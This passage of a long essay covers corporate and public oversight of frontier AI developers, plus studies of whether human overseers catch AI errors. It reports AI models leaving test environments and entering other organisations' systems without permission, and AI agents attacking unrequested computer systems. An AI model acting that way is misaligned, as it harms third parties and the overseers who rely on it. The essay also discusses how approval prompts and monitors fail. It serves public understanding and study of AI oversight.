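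Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would not reduce this control. The pledge weakens the financial motive to launch early but leaves much of it. Each founder owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November, so a founder who gave away 80% would still have more than $4 billion in the company.

The trust's four directors can outvote the other three only if all four seats are filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found in early October that one of the four was empty. The trust's directors therefore held three of the six occupied seats, and under the charter then in force the chief executive broke ties. According to *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, a board committee can also reject the trust's choice of director for one of the four seats, or its decision to remove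 that director without cause, and refer the matter to a vote of employees.

The trust's power has no end date, but others can amend it. Critics used to worry mainly about investors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could still end it. Anthropic has now published the trust agreement with its filing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. If so, the trust is fairly safe from outside shareholders but depends on the goodwill of the people it is meant to supervise.

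### OpenAI's foundation

A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business, which is also a public benefit corporation. The current structure dates from October 2025, when OpenAI reached an agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one within the company's own risk thresholds. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

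In the release example, the committee could order the three-month delay itself, which Anthropic's trustees could not. But OpenAI's overseers are less separate from their company than Anthropic's trustees are from theirs. When the structure took effect, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. The foundation also owned about a quarter of the company, so its charitable budget grows with the share price.

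Two public officials can enforce the agreement, a safeguard that Anthropic's structure lacks, but they can also agree to change it. A critic quoted in Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for changes if the structure made it hard to go public at a good valuation.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The companies agreed to four layers of controls (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December the White House published dates for these controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

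| Layer | What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use | Publish a roadmap by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | To have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Hire by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing |
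| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that someone fixes any problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Under the frontier AI safety accord, each company chooses its own auditor. The text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) requires only that the company "partner with" an independent auditor, which leaves open whether an auditor chosen this way will stay independent. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and has no penalties.

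Suppose the company in the release example hires an auditor on 31 December and launches its model on 4 January. It has met the deadline, even if the auditor reports in June that the pathogen tests were useless. The board committee may be more valuable than the auditor, because it lets the safety team reach independent directors without going through the chief executive.

### Why trust insiders?

The company's scientists saw the odd test runs before anyone else knew the model existed. Insiders have also found and disclosed real problems like this. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed testing incidents too. An evaluator who received only the finished models might never have learned of these incidents.

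Insiders can also act faster than a government agency. A head of safety with the authority to stop a training run can do so immediately, whereas an agency would first have to learn of the danger, establish its legal power and perhaps defend its order in court. None of the bills that would let an American agency stop a training run has become law.

The most distinctive argument is about selection, the first of Madison's two strategies. A company can look for people who have already given something up for safety, for example by leaving a well-paid job over it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with its direction. Such people may be useful where no rule applies. An employee who is afraid of causing an epidemic may ask whether the list of required tests is missing one, whereas an employee who only wants to comply will stop when the list is complete. The ban on trustees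 owning stock serves Madison's second strategy, which is to take precautions "for keeping them virtuous".

Relying on mission-minded insiders to govern a company works only if whoever selects them can distinguish people who are committed to the mission from people who are only good at sounding committed. The committed people must also have enough power to prevail in a disagreement, and they must still want to prevail when the company is worth more than a trillion dollars.

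### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's board tested the second of these conditions on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The board belonged to the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, so it clearly had the legal power to do this. Three of the four were outside directors who held no shares in the company.

More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed it too. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

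Staff who cared a great deal about safety could reasonably have thought the board's decision a mistake, because the board had barely explained it. The episode is often told instead as a defeat of safety by money, and employees did have money at stake, since they were about to be able to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated for OpenAI's new board and, according to OpenAI's summary, found that the old board had acted within its discretion, that Altman's conduct did not require dismissal, and that the decision did not come from concerns about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information for years and had given the board inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes.

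If Toner is right, the board lacked the information that insiders are supposed to have. Part-time directors see what managers show them, so they may know little more than a regulator would. On either account, legal control was not enough, because the board could dismiss the chief executive but couldn't make 700 employees work for the replacement.

Treating staff as a safeguard calls for caution. At OpenAI, staff objected to the overseers. Anthropic's employees could now have the deciding vote in a dispute between a board committee and the trust, and many of them own shares.

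### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic's 2023 framework committed it to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In February 2026 the company replaced this with a weaker policy. It now publishes regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, and separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *TIME* reported that Anthropic would consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

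Anthropic's main reason was that its rivals would carry on. It argued that if the most careful developer stops, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also argued that tests could not show clearly when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, and that one company could not manage the strongest safeguards without government help.

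The first argument can be correct. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 2% with Anthropic in the race and 2.5% if it stops and a careless rival takes the lead. Pausing would then make everyone less safe. But nobody can measure these figures, and the people estimating them own shares whose value depends on the answer. The policy and the reasons given for it therefore can't show whether a founder who approved it cared about humanity or only about the share price.

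The change also affects how useful a safety framework is. The 2023 commitment mattered most in the situation where keeping it would be hard, and Anthropic withdrew it once that situation looked likely. Even if the founders are as principled as before, outsiders can't rely on a promise that the company can withdraw when its judgement changes.

### Staff ask for outside help

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development.

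The signers were self-selected, so the letter doesn't show what most staff believe. It is still striking evidence, because self-government relies on the knowledge and commitment of insiders like these, and they asked for outside help. They may not trust their employers, or they may trust them but think no company can slow down while its competitors don't. Either way, a safety team can't solve the problem by winning an argument inside its own company.

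Anthropic takes the second view. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed the call. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company even if other companies don't, but will take the other steps only if the whole industry does.

### "Not a safe AI company"

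On 18 November, as Anthropic was about to list its shares, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the February decision. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. Some signatories want to slow AI development and others want to speed it up, so they presumably disagree about what a safe company would do.

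Anthropic's own filing supports the charge about racing. Mowshowitz describes self-improving AI as the company's core business plan and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

Anthropic's published arguments include the reply that the danger comes from the race, which one company can't end by leaving. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei opposes a general pause but proposes laws that would bind every frontier developer, including Anthropic. The laws would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture".

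Defenders can also point out that Anthropic publishes more about its failures than it has to. In the foreword to the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's president, Daniela Amodei, claims significant progress but adds that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". Critics can accept all of this and still object that openness about a danger doesn't reduce it much if the company continues regardless, and that the laws Dario Amodei wants don't yet exist. Until they do, the decision to continue belongs to seven founders, a board and four trustees, none of whom the public chose.

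## Divided power: everyone is corruptible, but not all at once

Elected governments have a better claim than company founders to decide which risks the public should bear. But a government with sole control of the most capable AI could use it to spy on opponents or to stay in office illegally. Supporters of divided power therefore want companies and governments to check each other. They accept that anyone can become corrupt, but bet that a developer, its evaluators, a government agency and the courts won't all do so at the same time.

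Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes this view in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He worries that AI will soon be too capable to be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He fears that a government could use AI to seize power before its courts and parliament could react, and that an AI company could come to resemble the East India Company, which had its own army and ruled much of India. Anthropic would gain or lose a great deal from any rules he proposes, so his proposals deserve as much suspicion as anyone else's.

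### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic published a plan for legislation, the *Advanced AI Framework*, with that essay in June 2026. The plan would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, if they earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report, examine the company's most capable models, question its staff, and say in a published review whether it agreed with the report.

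The framework then offers lawmakers several ways to let a government agency block or deter unsafe models. Most of its mechanisms assume that somebody will misbehave.

| Device | Failing it guards against |
|---|---|
| The government rates evaluators and assigns highly rated ones at random | A developer hires the most lenient evaluator |
| An industry-wide fund or the government pays evaluators | An evaluator softens a report to keep a client |
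| The agency can act only on four listed grounds | Officials invent a reason to punish a company |
| The agency must ask a court to impose a penalty | Officials misuse their power before anyone reviews the case |
| The agency holds equally capable models to the same standards | Officials favour friends or punish critics |

If the government assigns evaluators by lottery, an evaluator can't win extra work by being lenient, and one that loses its high rating may get no work at all. Self-interest then favours rigour, as Hume would have wanted. In an experiment in India, a similar combination of random assignment and central payment made pollution auditors' reports more accurate. But the framework says only that agencies "could" assign evaluators this way, particularly in high-stakes cases. Its basic requirement is that each developer engage at least one qualified evaluator, which would let developers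 shop around for a lenient one. Ratings also give the government some influence over evaluators, since a hostile administration could mark down those who clear a company it dislikes.

The limits on the agency are stricter. It could act if a developer had not published the required reports, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's review found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could not act on its own assessment of the risk.

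In the release example, suppose the evaluator concludes that the odd test runs were flukes, while virologists at the agency think the danger is real. The agency would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified or had been rushed, even if its real objection is that the evaluator was wrong. This stops competent officials from acting on a real danger, though the rule is meant to stop biased officials from inventing one. Brennan and Buchanan accepted the same drawback when they argued for rules strict enough to restrain rogues.

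If the evaluator finds a danger, the agency could seek fines, a ban on the developer's next models until it fixes the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could act before going to court, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Most of these remedies would apply after a launch, because the evaluator's finding concerns models "as deployed" and the review covers the latest risk report, which may be months old. In his essay, Amodei asks for something stronger, a power to block releases like the one the US aviation regulator has, although that regulator let Boeing do much of the checking of the 737 MAX.

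Anthropic would also keep the states as a check. Congress could override state laws on catastrophic AI risk only by passing a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strictest measures. Complying with that law would not protect a developer from lawsuits under state law.

### From launches to training

By September Amodei no longer thought that testing and reporting on models was enough. AI was speeding up the development of better AI, and AI agents at OpenAI had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's. They would examine both the training process and the finished models, and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

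In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposes making embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and audits part of federal law. The plan also includes measures to pace the whole industry and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to the summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), the government could block training and releases, and impose the 60- to 90-day wait between models.

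The power over training matters because a company can use a model to build its successor without releasing either of them. The June framework asks developers to report on risky internal use, but the penalties it lists mainly concern deployment. The November plan would also bring the evaluator closer to the evidence. In the release example, an evaluator who works alongside the company's scientists might hear about the odd runs the same afternoon instead of reading about them months later. But an evaluator who gets to know those scientists may also find it harder to write a report that ruins their launch.

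*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic. Their prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, though *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that the White House may still resist.

### Laux's six principles

Laux reached a similar design from democratic theory. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka had argued that people can trust democracies partly because democracies build distrust into their institutions. Elections, courts and the separation of powers protect citizens who have trusted the wrong person. From Sztompka's longer list, Laux derived six principles for overseeing AI, mainly in public institutions.

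The principle of justification requires an institution to give reasons for its oversight arrangements and show, preferably with tests, that its overseers can do the job. Periodical mandates limit how long an auditor serves. Collective decisions involve several people, for the same reason that a jury has twelve members. Limited competence, in the legal sense of limited powers, keeps any one body from taking over. Justiciability and accountability let people appeal or sue when oversight fails, and transparency means publishing how overseers work and how well they perform.

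Laux admits that these principles can conflict. If an auditor needs a year to understand a developer's systems and must leave after three, the auditor spends a third of the term still learning. He suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence. Groups can copy or amplify one member's mistake, and he thinks a group of two is almost always too small to gain much from pooling judgements. Limiting a competent agency's powers may mean giving a decision to a less competent one. He proposes having several overseers with similar technical ability, perhaps competing with each other, so that other institutions don't simply defer to the one that seems most expert.

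Laux concludes that every principle that applies to a group of overseers should improve their incentives, but that the effect on their competence is less certain and can be negative. The same is true of Anthropic's framework, in which pooled funding and random assignment make an evaluator freer to report the odd runs but no better at understanding them. The framework also requires only one evaluator, so it doesn't guarantee the second opinion that Laux's principle of collective decisions would call for.

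### Soldiers who refuse

People who want to seize power illegally have always needed help, such as soldiers to clear the streets, officials to sign the papers, and engineers to cut off the phones. Each of these people can refuse, so they form a check on power that few constitutions mention.

On 3 December 2024 the president of South Korea, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Within hours 190 members got into the chamber and voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it said parliament could vote so quickly because citizens had resisted and soldiers and police had carried out their orders passively. But refusal doesn't always work. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, and in June soldiers killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands.

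This check is stronger when more people have to cooperate. Suppose an unlawful operation needs 500 people, and each has a 1% chance of refusing or of warning a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that all 500 cooperate is under 1% (0.99⁵⁰⁰). If AI takes over the work of 490 of them, the chance that the other ten all cooperate is about 90%. Amodei makes this argument about a fully automated drone army, which could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to reject.

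He proposes that autonomous weapons respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers instead of blindly following commands. Judges or a legal review panel might hold an "off switch". He would also ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, including in police work, and stop the government from buying Americans' personal data in bulk to analyse with AI. Anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, would have a right to AI advice at least as capable as the AI used against them. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), go further, arguing that AI agents working for the government should be designed to refuse to break important laws.

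Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude is supposed to consider whether the power comes from a fair process such as an election, whether courts and a free press can still hold the person who has it to account, and whether that person is acting openly. The constitution absolutely forbids only a few things, including helping a group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

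This would be a useful check if it worked, but unlike 500 soldiers, who each decide for themselves, 500 copies of Claude may all make the same decision. They might all refuse, which would be a stronger check than any army has provided, or they might all believe the same forged court order. Anthropic can also retrain the model, the constitution doesn't cover some of Anthropic's specialised models, and a rival could train a model that never refuses.

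An AI's refusals also give power to whoever trained it. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued, and federal courts disagreed about whether to suspend the label during the case. Anthropic's refusal was a private check on government power, but it also meant that an unelected company was setting limits on an elected government's military. It would be better to set those limits in law, because then neither the company nor the Pentagon could change them alone.

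### Who gains from the rules?

Many critics suspect that Anthropic wants regulation because the company would profit from it. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and a year later he dismissed the November plan in similar terms. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued since 2023 that licensing AI would protect large companies from smaller and open-source competitors.

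VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, read the companies' requests for limits as an admission that they trust neither themselves nor each other. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quotes them and adds that the companies may simply want to block new competitors. Some supporters of regulation are also suspicious. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks rules are necessary but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

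The economic argument is sound in principle. If complying costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of the budget of a company spending $50 billion, but 5% of the budget of a challenger spending $1 billion. Anthropic's framework would exempt most start-ups, but a challenger with no revenue could still exceed the $1 billion threshold for research. The proposed waiting period would slow the leader, but it could also protect its lead, because a rival that trained a much stronger model would have to wait too. The companies might therefore stay in the same order.

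Other parts of the framework are hard to explain as self-protection. An industry trying to protect itself would usually ask Congress to override state laws and shield compliant companies from lawsuits, but Anthropic argues against immunity and for strict limits on federal override. Penalties would also rise with a company's global revenue. Capture seems a greater danger later, when the agency takes advice from industry and others in its annual review of which developers the rules cover. Stigler would expect the largest companies to send the most people to give that advice.

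### A power to block, used politically

An official who can stop a dangerous model can also stop a harmless one that belongs to a critic of the president. Suppose an agency issues an emergency order a week before a company's launch, and a court overturns it six weeks later. The framework's equal-treatment rule would help the company win the case, but by then its competitor has launched and signed the customers. Other developers may then decide not to criticise the administration.

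Defenders of the framework can reply that officials already have this kind of power. Two days after Anthropic published it, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of the company's models, and members of Congress had to ask for the criteria. Published grounds, a court hearing and equal treatment would improve on that. But these safeguards would restrain officials only if the new law also limited the older powers. Otherwise an administration that expected to lose in court could use export controls instead.

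### Who can say no?

Dividing power can also give everybody a small part in a decision and leave nobody able to stop it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) argues that different groups build AI, check it and have the authority to stop it, with no structure to connect them. Companies build the systems and make the decisions. Evaluators can warn but can't stop anything, and governments can regulate only within their own borders.

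Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that embedded evaluators with only a desk in the building and a right to publish lack the independence and powers of a bank supervisor. A bank supervisor doesn't depend on the bank for pay and can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and finally freeze a product or block a dividend. Rosenbacke and colleagues would pay AI supervisors from a pooled fund and let them halt a short list of actions, such as starting a very large training run or letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment. The person with this power would not report to the chief executive. Three of the four co-authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing such decisions.

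Anthropic's framework is open to the same objection even though it includes an agency and courts. A model can be stopped because of its risks only if the developer or an evaluator reports the danger, the agency sues, and a judge agrees. If each step had an independent 80% chance of happening when the danger was real, the model would be stopped only about half the time (0.8³). The framework does better when a developer skips the evaluation, because that alone is grounds for action.

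Letting any one of them stop a model would catch more dangers, but it would also block more harmless models and revive Madison's worry that someone timid or spiteful might hold a veto. As a compromise, *Who Can Say No?* suggests a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, with a fast appeal. Companies could agree to this by contract before any law required it. However, a contract binds only those who sign it, and a company facing an expensive stop might withdraw.

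Even a clear power to stop is useless if its holder never uses it. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and had raised concerns for years, but never used its strongest measures before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want each AI company to begin by naming the person who can stop a launch, and to say whether anyone has ever used or tested that power.

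## Can overseers notice what they are meant to catch?

An overseer who can stop an AI system may also fail to do so because they don't notice the danger. Of the three assumptions about overseers, competence is the easiest to test, because researchers can plant an error and count how many people find it. They have done this many times with operators, but the evidence about experts and the public is less direct.

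### Green's survey

By 2021 many governments used software to help decide who got bail, benefits or a visit from child protection, and many rules required a person to oversee it. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 such laws, bills, guidelines and manuals. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stressed that staff could use their own discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green compared these policies with research on how people use such software, and concluded that people can't reliably provide any of the three kinds of oversight.

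Police in London trusted a live facial recognition system too much, believing its matches were correct about three times as often as they were. American judges trusted their software too little. They often overruled its recommendations to release defendants before trial, which kept more people in jail, and many were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Advice to be more sceptical might have helped the police officers, but not the judges. Green also cites a more encouraging case, in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of their software's mistakes.

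Green thought that ineffective oversight also does harm, because it reassures people about software that an agency should never have adopted. Green would require agencies to publish evidence that their overseers improve decisions, and to win public approval, before using the software. Most of the research in the survey predates chatbots, which can explain their answers in words, and those explanations could in principle make their mistakes easier to spot.

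### Doctors and wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 that tested whether doctors notice errors in ChatGPT's suggestions. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six suggestions. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

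Doctors given some flawed suggestions averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors given only error-free ones. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If all of it came from the three cases with flawed suggestions, these doctors scored about 28 points lower on those cases.

But the comparison group had correct advice from ChatGPT, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping rather than bad advice doing harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals that measured accuracy against a baseline. Correct advice greatly improved their accuracy, while wrong advice lowered it significantly below the baseline. The review also reports that people defer more when an answer is hard to check. Explanations don't consistently reduce the problem, and sometimes increase people's trust in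 a wrong answer.

Experience helps more than explanations do. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by experience.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
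|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the beginners, but they still made mistakes on most of those scans. The percentages may not carry over to a real hospital, because the researchers invented the suggestions and made 12 of the 40 wrong, an unusually high rate. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation in breast imaging, also found that more highly trained doctors were much less prone to automation bias.

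Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some specialists received a chatbot's assessment of their patients. The researchers did little better than guessing when they tried to tell from the notes which doctors had received one, so the doctors probably weren't copying the chatbot wholesale. The result is weaker evidence that doctors would catch the chatbot's errors, because a doctor can write an original note and still repeat a chatbot's mistake.

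### Approving what agents do

An AI agent may ask its user for permission dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone shows little about how carefully users review requests, since most are harmless and a careful user would approve those too.

Anthropic paid for a test with 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were in an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the routine requests. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% after a tester had answered 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Requiring human approval as well would have raised this to only 89.6%, because people refused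 six commands that the software had allowed.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check, rather than human approval, its default, so it had an interest in people doing badly. The testers also weren't risking their own code, and someone whose company's database was at risk might read more carefully. Still, the drop from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue. Anthropic's real users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents, which suggests that people pay more attention when the agent asks them fewer and larger questions.

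In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people without a software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, for example by reading private messages or publicly announcing that the user was travelling. The 34 people who had to approve every action let through 96 of 238 such overreaches, or 40%.

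Another 35 participants wrote their own rules in advance and let through 60%. For most kinds of action they chose the rule "ask", and then usually approved the action when the assistant asked. They felt about as much in control as everyone else.

Some of these people may have noticed the extra action and liked it. For example, 30 of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. The 40% may therefore overstate how often people failed to notice. However, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns designers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than what users want.

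### Does the skill fade?

An operator who catches errors today may lose the ability after a few years of letting the machine do the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The researchers looked only at 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of those performed in the three months before the AI was introduced and 22.4% of those performed in the three months after.

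The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a drop of six percentage points is surprising. But the study was observational, the patients differed somewhat between the two periods, and the doctors were busier in the second. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani notes that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and questions whether someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

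A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before they used AI and 30.0% after they stopped. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small loss.

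Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The effect may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. This is only partly reassuring, because overseers have to keep working alongside the AI. Neither study measured how well doctors catch the AI's mistakes. *The oversight paradox*, from the World Economic Forum, argues more broadly that better AI weakens oversight by taking over the practice that keeps overseers skilled. The colonoscopy studies make this plausible but don't establish it.

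### The school in Minab

Operators may face much worse conditions in war. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven, an AI-enabled system made by Palantir, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) says that press reports citing US officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

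The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so outsiders can't tell what the people who approved the strike saw, how long they had, or whether the AI recommended the target. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but several teams presumably worked at once, so each team may have had much longer per target.

The explanations in the press reports would call for different remedies. If military records still listed the school as a military site, an officer who spent an hour checking the target against them would have approved it anyway, and a recent photograph would have helped more than extra time. If the officer trusted the software without checking, extra time might have helped. If somebody warned that the building was a school and a superior ignored the warning, at least one overseer was competent, and the failure came afterwards.

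### How well experts judge

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting some 82,000 forecasts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). They came from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics, and covered events both in and outside their fields. The experts did little better than if they had called every outcome equally likely, and worse than simple statistical rules. Experts who appeared often in the media tended to do worse than less famous ones.

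Tetlock's later results were more encouraging. In a forecasting tournament that US intelligence funded from 2011 to 2015, he and Barbara Mellers found that some people forecast consistently well and that about an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly 10%. But these forecasters usually learned within a year whether they were right. An evaluator who clears a model after estimating that it has a 1% chance of helping to cause an epidemic will probably see no epidemic, and will learn almost nothing about whether the estimate was right.

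Even good forecasters disagree with specialists about the risk of catastrophe. In a 2022 tournament that Tetlock helped to run, the typical specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the typical top forecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of argument barely changed these estimates. Both groups also underestimated AI's progress. The specialists gave an 8.6% chance, and the forecasters 2.3%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so in July of that year. The specialists were less wrong, which is modest support for relying on them, but not for trusting their predictions very far ahead.

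Safety researchers also disagree about which work is worth doing. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked experienced researchers to compare proposals for AI safety research. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores, and the test kept only judgements in which they reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the preferred answer on 77% of the resulting 92 pairs, compared with 50% by guessing.

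Nobody knows whether the preferred proposals would have worked better, so the 77% measures agreement, not accuracy. Choosing a promising proposal is also different from recognising a dangerous model. But if experienced people disagree this much even after discussion, and with the judgements they felt less sure of excluded, one expert's verdict on a few unusual test runs should not settle whether a model is safe.

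AI can't yet make up for what human overseers miss. In August, the best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, and when Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one below it. Software did far better than people at blocking dangerous commands, where the right answer was clear, but it does much worse at judging research, where even experts disagree.

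### Evaluators who doubt their own methods

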